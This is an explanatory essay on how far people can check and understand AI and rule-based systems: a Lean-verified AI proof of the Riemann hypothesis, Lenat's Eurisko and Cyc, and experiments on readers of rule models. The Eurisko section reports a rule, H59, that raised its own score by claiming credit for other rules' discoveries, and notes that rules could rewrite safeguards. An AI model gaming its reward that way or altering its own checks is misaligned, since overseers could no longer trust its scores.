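Alpöge first said there was no paper because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and it would be inappropriate to post such a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop.'" Three days later he said the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real length was about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge had deliberately made the Lean version long because he finds big numbers funny. He added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end." Imperatrice (2026)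 reports in *« C'était une blague »* that he also admitted his code was full of rubbish, but stood by the proof.

Volunteers had already started trying to shrink the proof. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, and the rest is tools the argument needs, including whole theories that Lean's library had never contained. Jay reports that deleting everything the final theorems don't depend on would have removed at most about 8% of the proof, and that the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

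Then, on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. They released a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original length. An ordinary computer with 12 cores can build it in an hour or two, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

Although 92% of the original proof was in use, more than 99% was unnecessary because a more direct proof existed. Similarly, a driver can't shorten a long detour by leaving out single streets, but can take a different route. The volunteers could trace which parts of the proof depended on which others, but that could not show them a more direct proof. Alpöge had predicted in his announcement that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", though he called this an intuition.

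The rewrite proves the same five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis, the corresponding statement for a larger family of functions called the Dirichlet L-functions, and three others. Rubinstein ran the rewrite through six kernels, and all of them accepted it. He didn't need to know how Sernau's group had shortened the proof or whether the new argument resembled the old one.

### Certainty without understanding

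Many mathematicians were unhappy with a proof that nobody understood. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has done much to promote Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought extracting its ideas would take years.

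Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, an upper bound on a certain sum over powers of primes. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Readers can learn the outline of the argument from the guide but still have to rely on the Lean code for its central part.

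In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further. They hold that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and above all must give them insight, so they don't accept that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis at all. One can define "proof" that way, but the definition doesn't affect where the zeros of the zeta function lie. Mathematicians can now use the hypothesis to prove other theorems.

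Understanding the argument would still be useful for other things. Alpöge expects the method to eventually prove a stronger conjecture, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis. Someone who understood the argument could judge whether he is right, which is impossible knowing only that six kernels accepted it. Terence Tao has argued that mathematicians should now give less credit for finding a proof first and more for digesting it, until a theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

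Mathematicians are worse off when they have neither understanding nor a formal check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by its AI, fewer than half of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three, none of which had Lean code, because of a misplaced minus sign. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton University says several of the papers in his field were too vague for anyone to verify, so he couldn't point to a specific flaw in them. The Riemann proof is also very hard to read, but it states every step precisely, and anyone can look up what a given line uses and which later lines use it.

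A person who trusts the kernel can be certain of a proof's conclusion without knowing what is in the millions of lines before it. Only the checker and the statement being proved have to be open to inspection. The system that found the proof doesn't have to be readable. Claude is a neural network, and nobody can follow how it arrived at the argument.

### Reading the statement

No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. He writes in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> does not equal *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

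Someone would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If somebody wrote "there are" instead of "for all", the theorem would mean only that some numbers fail to satisfy the equation. The numbers 1, 1 and 1 prove this, because 1 + 1 is not 1, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

The danger was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was already in Mathlib and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must return something for every input. The reviewers also had to check that Alpöge's files didn't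 redefine any of these terms. They wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that his theorem matched it.

Of OpenAI's 290 October results with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

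Even when the statement is right, the check covers only the Lean proof, not any written version. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) find that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. When an AI translates a written argument into Lean, it may replace a faulty step with a different one that works, and the kernel will accept the result. This is no reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked, but people who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be reading an argument that nobody has checked. Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because it came without a paper.

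Even reading a statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. To understand the Lean statement, a person has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Mathlib but in a library that an AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in the definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.

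## Eurisko and Cyc, with rules written by a program and rules written by hand

A proof checker's rules stay the same while it runs, and every step it accepts is certain. Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) spent most of his career on rules of thumb, which are useful but have exceptions. Eurisko, a program he developed around 1980, wrote many of its own rules. For Cyc, which he launched in 1984, people wrote tens of millions of statements and rules by hand. Lenat and his colleagues could read any rule in either system.

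### Rules that change other rules

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program from the mid-1970s that explored mathematics. Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "to explore a concept, look for examples of it". AM combined and altered these concepts, and arrived at addition, multiplication and prime numbers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of its new concepts that were any good later fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat thought that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers, and that the program needed to find new heuristics as it ran.

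Lenat stored Eurisko's heuristics in the same form as everything else the program worked on. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, calls this form a unit, a record with named slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for what kind of thing it was, how well it hit its targets, and how much it was worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Its worth started at 500 and fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armor to stop it. A heuristic's unit had slots for its conditions, its actions and its own worth. Since heuristics operated on units and were units themselves, one heuristic could rewrite another, or itself.

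For example, one of Eurisko's heuristics was to generalize anything that had often worked well. A heuristic called H12 had often worked well, so Eurisko tried to generalize it by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version seemed relevant much more often than H12 but was actually relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of these, which became permanent, prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

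A sensible rule could also do damage. One of Eurisko's heuristics was to replace *g* with *f* wherever possible if *f* can often be used in place of *g* and takes fewer resources. Lisp, the language Eurisko was written in, has two tests for equality. EQUAL checks whether two expressions have the same contents, while the faster EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory. EQ often gives the same answer as EQUAL, so Eurisko started replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. Lenat had usually written EQUAL for a reason, and most of the replacements were bugs. Yet the same exploration also revealed a flaw in that version of Lisp that made EQUAL needlessly slow.

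Lenat's early attempts to have heuristics improve one another gave terrible results "time after time". A heuristic had just two main slots, IF and THEN, and each slot could hold more than a page of code. A random change to that much code nearly always breaks it. Over six years, Lenat split these slots into many specialized ones, such as one for printing a message at the end, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Each new slot had a known purpose and format, and changes to its contents often produced something useful. The code in the original two slots was as readable as the code in the later ones, but neither Lenat nor the program could predict much about what a change to it would do.

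### The rule that took credit for others' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko invented, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues examined it but "could not understand at first" what was so good about it. They then monitored it as it ran and found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rewarded heuristics for their discoveries, so H59's worth rose even though it hadn't discovered anything.

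Lenat did not print H59's text, but an action that writes a name in a slot looks like ordinary bookkeeping. Reading the rule wasn't enough to predict its effect, which depended on another part of the program that used the names in that slot to decide how much each heuristic was worth. H59 drew attention because of its score, and checking which slots it changed explained the score. Readable records made it possible to find the fault, but only after it had occurred.

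Fixing it was harder because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

Only protected code can guarantee that no heuristic in Eurisko will take credit as H59 did, whatever rules the program invents. The guarantee holds if only protected code can write in the list of discoverers and it enters only the heuristic that made the discovery. Nobody has to predict the new rules. But a heuristic might still raise its score another way, such as by changing the number in its own worth slot, unless the protected code covers that too. The programmer has to think of each loophole or wait for the program to find it.

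During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced another strange rule, a heuristic for deleting every heuristic the program had invented. This heuristic was itself one of the first deleted. If Eurisko had happened to start elsewhere in the list, it might have deleted many useful rules first.

Lenat had hoped that the program would also improve the procedure that chose its tasks, so he stored that procedure as units. The program's changes to it always produced bugs. He still found it useful to have the procedure in readable form, because the program could show a user which function it was running and why, and could detect when a run was probably stuck in a loop.

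### Ninety-six ships

Eurisko's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in the Traveller series. Players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, following well over a hundred pages of rules. They choose about 50 features for each ship, such as armor and engines, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. According to Lenat, the game's designers had run computer models of the game and were convinced that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships. Most players entered similar fleets.

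Lenat had never played the game. He described it to Eurisko in 146 units and gave the program a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and tried to derive a design rule from the differences between the winner and the loser. It found that more ships were better, then that smaller ships were better, and that heavy armor was worth more than agility. The final fleet had 96 ships, 75 of which were slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small missile weapons.

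In a typical battle at the 1981 national tournament, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5, leaving Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. After three more exchanges, Eurisko had 46 and its opponent had 1. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. The program had found this idea when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a hopeless fleet because the enemy kept missing it. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, this ship could hold the line while the rest withdrew for repairs, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

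Many of these advantages came from oddities in the rulebook. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a ship with 370 people was left with 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. The game's designers knew every rule, and each rule was simple arithmetic, but they had not foreseen which fleets the rules would favor. They changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with fast, unarmored ships.

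Lenat divided the credit for the victory 60/40 between himself and the program. About every 12 hours of computing, he went through the results, deleted rules he considered wrong and rewarded ones he liked. The program ran for 1,300 hours in all, so he did this about a hundred times. This worked because he could read the rules, but because he intervened, the winning fleet doesn't show what Eurisko would have done unsupervised.

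### What rests on Lenat's word

Nearly everything known about how Eurisko worked internally comes from Lenat, including the accounts of the rule that deleted itself, the division of credit and the way the program came up with its ships. Johnson also describes the rule that took credit, with small differences, but he had interviewed Lenat and drew on his paper.

The evidence for the tournament is better. A Traveller journal printed the 1981 fleet, and *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, by collins355, reproduces a list with 75 missile ships of a "Eurisko class", built from hollowed-out asteroids. Pete, a player who tried to reconstruct both tournaments about 35 years later, knew of the 1981 list but was still looking for the 1982 fleet.

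*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of new rules, confirms that in 1981 armored "Rocks" with nuclear missiles beat the sleek warships many had expected to win. Housman also wanted to abolish repairs during battles and give every attacker some chance of hitting the "impossible to hit" ships. He complained that designers were buying weapons just to absorb damage, which Lenat says was the purpose of the lasers on Eurisko's ships. But the draft never mentions Lenat or a computer program, and it presents these tricks as common practice. It supports Lenat's account of what won but doesn't show that people couldn't have found the same loopholes.

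Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself and later said he had no copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that programmers found it in Stanford University's archives in November 2023, in files that were password-protected until his death. seveno4's *EURISKO* is a version that runs on a modern computer. Others can now study how the program assigned credit, which no outsider could do when Lenat reported the fault. But the code alone can't confirm what happened in a particular run 40 years ago, especially one that Lenat interrupted every morning to remove rules.

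### Common sense in tens of millions of statements

Cyc was Lenat's attempt to give a computer the everyday knowledge that AM and Eurisko lacked. Lenat (1995) gives some examples. Nobody eats while asleep. A person's nose is normally visible, and the heart is not. Cutting a lump of peanut butter in two leaves two smaller lumps, but cutting a table in two does not leave two tables. Books rarely say such things because writers assume readers know them.

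Cyc had about a million assertions in 1995 and tens of millions by 2023, by which time Lenat's company, Cycorp, had put 2,000 person-years into it. In the 2025 essay *Cyc*, Liu puts the total at 30 million assertions and the cost at 200 million dollars. XCON, by comparison, had 6,200 rules. Reading Cyc's 30 million assertions at one every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would take more than 40 years.

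Cycorp's staff write the assertions in CycL, a formal language designed to express anything that people can say in English. Many rule languages can only state facts about objects. CycL also allows statements about other statements, such as that one country hopes another believes something. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate how the system reasons with a question. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The system has the following rules, among others:

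- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- People love their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- If someone you love accomplishes something significant and you find out, it makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. It therefore concludes that the person is smiling, and the chain of steps is the explanation for that conclusion.

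Every step is logically valid, but the conclusion isn't certain, because almost all of the rules have exceptions. Some parents don't love their children, and some happy people don't smile. Unlike a Lean proof, an argument built from such rules gets weaker as it gets longer, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If an argument needs a hundred independent premises and each holds 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that all of them hold in a given case. The conclusion may still be true for another reason, but the argument gives it little support.

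### What happens when somebody adds an assertion

Each assertion in Cyc belongs to one or more contexts, called microtheories, and only assertions that apply in the same microtheory have to be consistent. For example, Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* microtheory but not in the one for the real world. Others cover particular periods, places, activities or people's beliefs, and by 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories. A specialized microtheory inherits assertions from more general ones. The one for Canadian professional hockey inherits assertions about hockey, Canadian sports and the real world. An error in a general microtheory can therefore spread to many others.

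Before adding an assertion, the staff make it as general as they can. A software tool then flags anything in the system that seems to contradict it. Often both statements are right, but in different contexts. If two assertions name different kings of Sweden, each belongs in the microtheory for the years of that king's reign.

A tool that compares a new rule with one existing assertion at a time will miss contradictions that depend on several assertions together. For example, Lenat and Marcus suggest generalizing "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The general rule fails for a car and its engine, which are different objects but share the engine's pistons. The contradiction appears only when the rule is combined with four other statements: the pistons are part of the engine, the engine is part of the car, a part of a part is a part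 of the whole, and the car is not the engine.

No tool could work out the consequences of every combination of Cyc's assertions. Lenat and Marcus estimate that one step of reasoning from everything in Cyc would yield tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps would yield trillions of trillions. Cyc draws conclusions only when it needs them to answer a question, so two assertions can conflict for years without anyone noticing.

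In Cyc, unlike in ordinary logic, a new assertion can remove conclusions as well as add them. Cyc has a rule that two groups of living things have no members in common unless a series of links makes one a subgroup of the other. This saves the staff from having to write roughly a hundred million rules such as "no moose is a mouse". But if somebody forgot to enter the link that makes dolphins mammals, Cyc would conclude that no dolphin is a mammal, and would withdraw that conclusion once the link was added. The rule is short and clear, but to know what follows from it, a reader has to know what is missing from the rest of the system.

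When Cyc finds arguments for conflicting answers, it uses further rules to choose between them. Suppose that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, that most people in the city of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives there. The first statement suggests that Fred speaks Spanish at home and the second that he speaks Basque. Cyc prefers the second because it is more specific, as R1 preferred its more specific rules. Adding the statement about Vitoria changes the answer for Fred, and for every other Spaniard in the city, without altering any existing assertion.

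### Eleven hundred ways to reason

A general theorem prover could in principle answer any question whose answer follows from Cyc's assertions, but in practice it is far too slow. Cycorp therefore stores the same knowledge in several forms and uses specialized reasoning modules that each handle one kind of problem quickly. One module deals with chains such as "Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States", and so on up to the Milky Way. It works them all out in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another module solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023.

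Cyc repeatedly picks the most efficient module that can make progress, until it solves the problem or runs out of time. Each module estimates how long it will need, and Cyc skips those that would be too slow and interrupts any that exceed their estimate. The general prover was the last resort. In a footnote, Lenat says that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out over decades. About ten years earlier, the team had "quietly turned the general theorem prover off". The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

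To predict whether Cyc will reach a conclusion that follows from its assertions, a person would also need to know which modules exist, how they estimate their own speed, and how long the user is willing to wait. If Cyc ran out of time before it found the argument about Vitoria, it would answer that Fred speaks Spanish. With more time, Cyc could find more arguments on either side, which could change an answer or supply a missing one.

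People can predict many of Cyc's answers without reading any CycL. Lenat and Marcus mention the question of how many thumbs Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had. Anyone would expect the answer "two" from what they know about people. The experts who checked R1's configurations could likewise judge them without knowing the rules. This kind of prediction fails on questions whose answers people don't already know, which is where it would be most useful.

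It is also hard to guarantee anything about all of Cyc's answers. The bank's 4% ceiling held because each of three rules stayed within it. In Cyc, almost any rule can have exceptions, and exceptions to those, and staff can add more at any time. An auditor could still check Cyc's output and block certain answers, such as any that name a patient.

### Inspectable reasons and trust

Lenat and Marcus published their case for explicit knowledge a month before Lenat died. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus (2023) calls himself "a junior partner" in the paper, so its account of Cyc is mainly Lenat's. Lenat and Marcus argue that language models produce plausible text that isn't necessarily correct. When a doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer, it cited a nonexistent article, attributing it to real authors and a real journal. They say a trustworthy AI should be able to explain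 each answer, respond to repeated "why?" questions until it reaches basic facts, and identify the source of each fact. Cyc records this reasoning and these sources for every argument it gives, for and against.

The example of Fred shows the strength of this idea. Cyc's answer rests on a false premise, since most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. Someone who knows the city and is surprised by the answer can ask for the reasons, see the false premise, find out who entered it and correct it. The correction then applies to everyone in Vitoria. The fault about dolphins would be just as easy to trace, and one new link would repair it.

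Sometimes Cyc's reasons can be tested separately. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for explanations of statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of which were coincidental. It connected one mutation to early osteoporosis through a chain of about ten steps. One step implied that the patients should also have slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, which researchers could check in their records.

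But a trace contains only the arguments Cyc found. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes plans for a system that doctors could use to find patients for clinical studies. Cyc was to give a clear chain of reasoning for each patient it selected. A doctor could check that reasoning against the patient's file, but would have no reasoning to check for a suitable patient the system had missed. Similarly, an auditor who reads every argument about Fred can't tell whether Cyc would have found a better one with more time.

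Eurisko was easier to debug than Cyc in one respect. H59 stood out because of a single suspicious number, and the developers could watch that one rule until they understood it. A wrong assertion in Cyc looks like the millions of others until it contributes to an answer that someone recognizes as wrong. However, Cyc never rewrites its own safeguards, and people who correct an assertion can expect it to stay as they left it.

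Lenat and Marcus proposed combining language models with Cyc rather than replacing them, with the model suggesting statements and Cyc checking them. One difficulty appeared in their own trial, when they asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether somebody had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation amazed the Cyc team at first, but a closer reading showed that it had the date, rather than the person, touching the object. Mathematicians now use a similar combination when Claude writes a proof and Lean checks it. But a checker for everyday arguments could confirm only that the steps follow from the premises, and most of the uncertainty is in the premises.

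Lenat and Marcus report no test of how often Cyc's answers are correct, and outsiders have had little chance to find out. In *Logic, Math and AI*, a tribute to Lenat, Wolfram calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it. He thinks its main lesson is that logic alone is not enough to represent the world. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) raises the same doubts about language models as Lenat and Marcus, but describes Cyc's reception outside the company as "lukewarm", possibly because Cyc is a closed system.

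*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a summary by Liu, who says Lenat predicted that Cyc would learn by reading and run its own experiments once it knew enough, and that this never happened. Liu concludes that the project failed and that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, a problem made worse by Cycorp's secrecy. This is a strong case against Lenat's larger ambition, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that people can trace and correct Cyc's answers, because a system can accurately report how it reached an answer without having general intelligence.

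More than 30 researchers still want a comprehensive store of knowledge that many AI systems could use. Their paper, *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), names Cyc as the model for the idea. If outsiders could inspect such a store, they could measure how often its conclusions are right and how often a correction in one place causes an error in another. Only Cycorp has been able to measure this for Cyc.

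## Experiments on people who read rule-based models

Nobody could read all of Cyc, so its size alone might explain why its answers are hard to predict. A model that fits on one screen is a fairer test of whether reading helps. Since about 2011, several groups of researchers have given volunteers a model made of a few rules or a short formula and asked them to work out what it would do. Most of these models are the kind that a program learns from data, but people read them the same way they would read rules written by a person.

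### Following the whole and understanding the parts

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes two things people may mean by a transparent model. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has a meaning a person can understand, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

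A model can have understandable parts without being small enough to work through by hand, and vice versa. Most of Cyc's assertions make sense individually, but nobody can step through them all. A neural network with two inputs, two middle units and one output has only nine adjustable numbers, so anyone with a calculator can work out its output in a minute or two, even if the numbers mean nothing to them. Lipton therefore argues that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

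A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict, called a leaf. Lipton points out that a tree can be very large even though each case needs only a few questions. For example, a tree with a million leaves may need only 20 yes-or-no questions per case. A reader could predict the verdict for any one case in a few minutes but would take months to check all million verdicts.

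Individual parts of a model can also be misleading. In a formula for flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age or a weak immune system. People at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, so without those other factors, vaccination can appear to raise the risk. Barbiero and colleagues add that some people can simulate a model that others can't. A student who thinks only in terms of straight lines can't simulate a quadratic formula that a researcher finds easy.

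### Recipes for aliens

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and gave them rules about what aliens like to eat or which medicines they need. Because the aliens were imaginary, participants could rely only on the rules. One rule might be that if an alien is calm, or is nodding while the sun shines, it wants either spices or vegetables with grains. Participants had to choose a suitable meal, judge whether a given meal was suitable, or say whether that judgment would change if one fact about the alien changed.

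In rule sets of 2 to 10 lines, each extra line added about a second to the time people needed to answer. Some rule sets defined a new term and used it in later rules, and each such term added about six seconds. Neither length nor new terms had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the type of question did. The odds of a correct answer were between 1.4 and 5.5 times lower for "what if" questions than for questions that asked people to choose a meal.

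These results come from careful readers who had already shown they could do the task. Lage and colleagues kept only the 367 participants who passed a set of practice questions and told them that accuracy mattered more than speed. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower.

People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time, which surprised the researchers. Programmers usually name anything they use repeatedly, partly to make their code easier to read. But a named concept requires two inference steps instead of one, because the reader has to work out whether it applies before using it in another rule. Large rule bases consist mostly of such chains of inference, so the small effect of length is less reassuring for a system like XCON than it seems.

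### Finding an oddity without knowing what to look for

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested people on decision trees that sort animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. The 69 respondents were students and researchers, mostly in computing, and 52 completed all the tasks.

| Task | Correct answers |
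|---|---|
| Say which class the tree assigns to an animal | 97.6% |
| Say whether the tree agrees with a general statement, for example about amphibians | 96.0% |
| Say which facts would have to change for an animal to end up in another class | 87.7% |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as being a flightless bird | 72.8% |

People checked general statements about a tree almost as accurately as they predicted single cases. They did much worse when the tree sent most animals of a class to one leaf and a few exceptions to another, and they had to name the property that set the exceptions apart. Experts in data mining got 89% of these questions right and students only 64%, although the two groups were equally good at checking statements. These questions used a separate set of trees, so the percentages are not strictly comparable with those for the other tasks, but the gap is wide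 for trees this small.

A model's layout matters too. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, trees, ordinary rules, and rules whose conditions combine several quantities in one formula. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly faster, more accurate and more confident with the tables. According to Piltaver and colleagues, these were single-hit tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each case. That may explain part of the advantage, because the reader never has to work out which of several matching rules takes priority.

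Another survey suggests the same explanation. For *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), researchers sent 70 undergraduates a short test on applying rules from five methods. Students were least accurate with the only method that links its rules by "else if", so that each rule counts only if no earlier one applies. The researchers guessed that the ordering was the cause. Lage and colleagues mention a similar 2016 finding by Lakkaraju's group that people described a model's behavior faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from ordered ones. Rule order caused trouble among XCON's thousands of rules, and it seems to confuse people even in a list short enough for a classroom test.

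Asking people whether a model seems convincing is no substitute for such tests. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) point out that a rule can be easy to apply but implausible, such as a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. They showed 390 people pairs of rules, one short and one long, and collected nearly 3,000 judgments of which was more plausible. People did not find the shorter rules more plausible, and on two of the four topics they slightly favored the longer ones. A designer who followed these judgments could choose rules that users find more plausible but take longer to apply.

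### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger series of experiments, with 3,800 participants, that used a formula instead of rules. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first experiment, one group had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another had a model that used eight. Half of each group could see the formula, and the other half saw only its results. The two-feature formula counted $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, plus a fixed adjustment. Both models gave the same rounded prices for almost every apartment in the test, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

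Participants first guessed what price the model would predict, and those who could see the two-feature formula guessed most accurately. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the average person in this group was more accurate than about 80% of people in the other groups. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen this formula seemed to have learned it, because their own price estimates for new apartments were close to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen.

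The people who could see the eight-feature formula made the worst guesses, even compared with people who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only when they went back over their data, but it happened in both experiments that asked for such guesses. Seeing eight numbers seems to have confused people more than it helped them.

Participants who could better predict the model's prices did not make better use of them. For ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done best to accept its prices. People with the clear two-feature model strayed from its prices about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature one. The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate toward the model's price. For example, someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model predict $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000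 has moved halfway. The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure either.

The researchers also tested whether people would correct a bad prediction. One apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, far more than they could be worth. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference was modest, between about a fifth and a third of a standard deviation by the same kind of calculation. For a less strange apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

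The difference disappeared in the third experiment, possibly because participants had estimated every price themselves before the model appeared, which may have led them to look more closely at each apartment. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, but not among people who also saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment.

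Yet Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the model's weakness by reading its formula. They could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they chose the strange apartments. They remark that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Reading the formula helped them find a way to make the model fail, but it did not help people who were trying to price an apartment.

Lipton discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If hospitals used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma might no longer get the care that had kept them alive. A doctor who saw the line about asthma in a readable model could recognize this danger without testing the model on any cases.

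The apartment experiments used only one kind of formula and one neighborhood, and their participants were laypeople recruited online. Real estate agents might have noticed the extra bathrooms regardless of what else was on the screen.

### Keeping models small

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for important decisions in the first place, instead of building opaque ones and trying to explain them afterwards. She held that small models can often match complex ones on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns with meaningful headings, such as age or number of previous offenses. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

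- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used. Anyone can apply the list in seconds and see that it doesn't use race, but checking whether prior offenses partly stand in for race requires data from outside the model.

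Rudin's explanation is that many data sets allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. The apartment-price models fit this explanation well, because the eight-feature formula was much harder to follow than the two-feature one but hardly more accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several other studies in which simple models did as well as complex ones.

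Barbiero and colleagues wrote in 2026 that interpretable models now perform comparably to powerful neural networks. But some models they count as interpretable first translate raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into concepts that people use, and then make a decision from those concepts. When a neural network does the translating, a person may be able to follow the decision but not how the network recognized the concepts.

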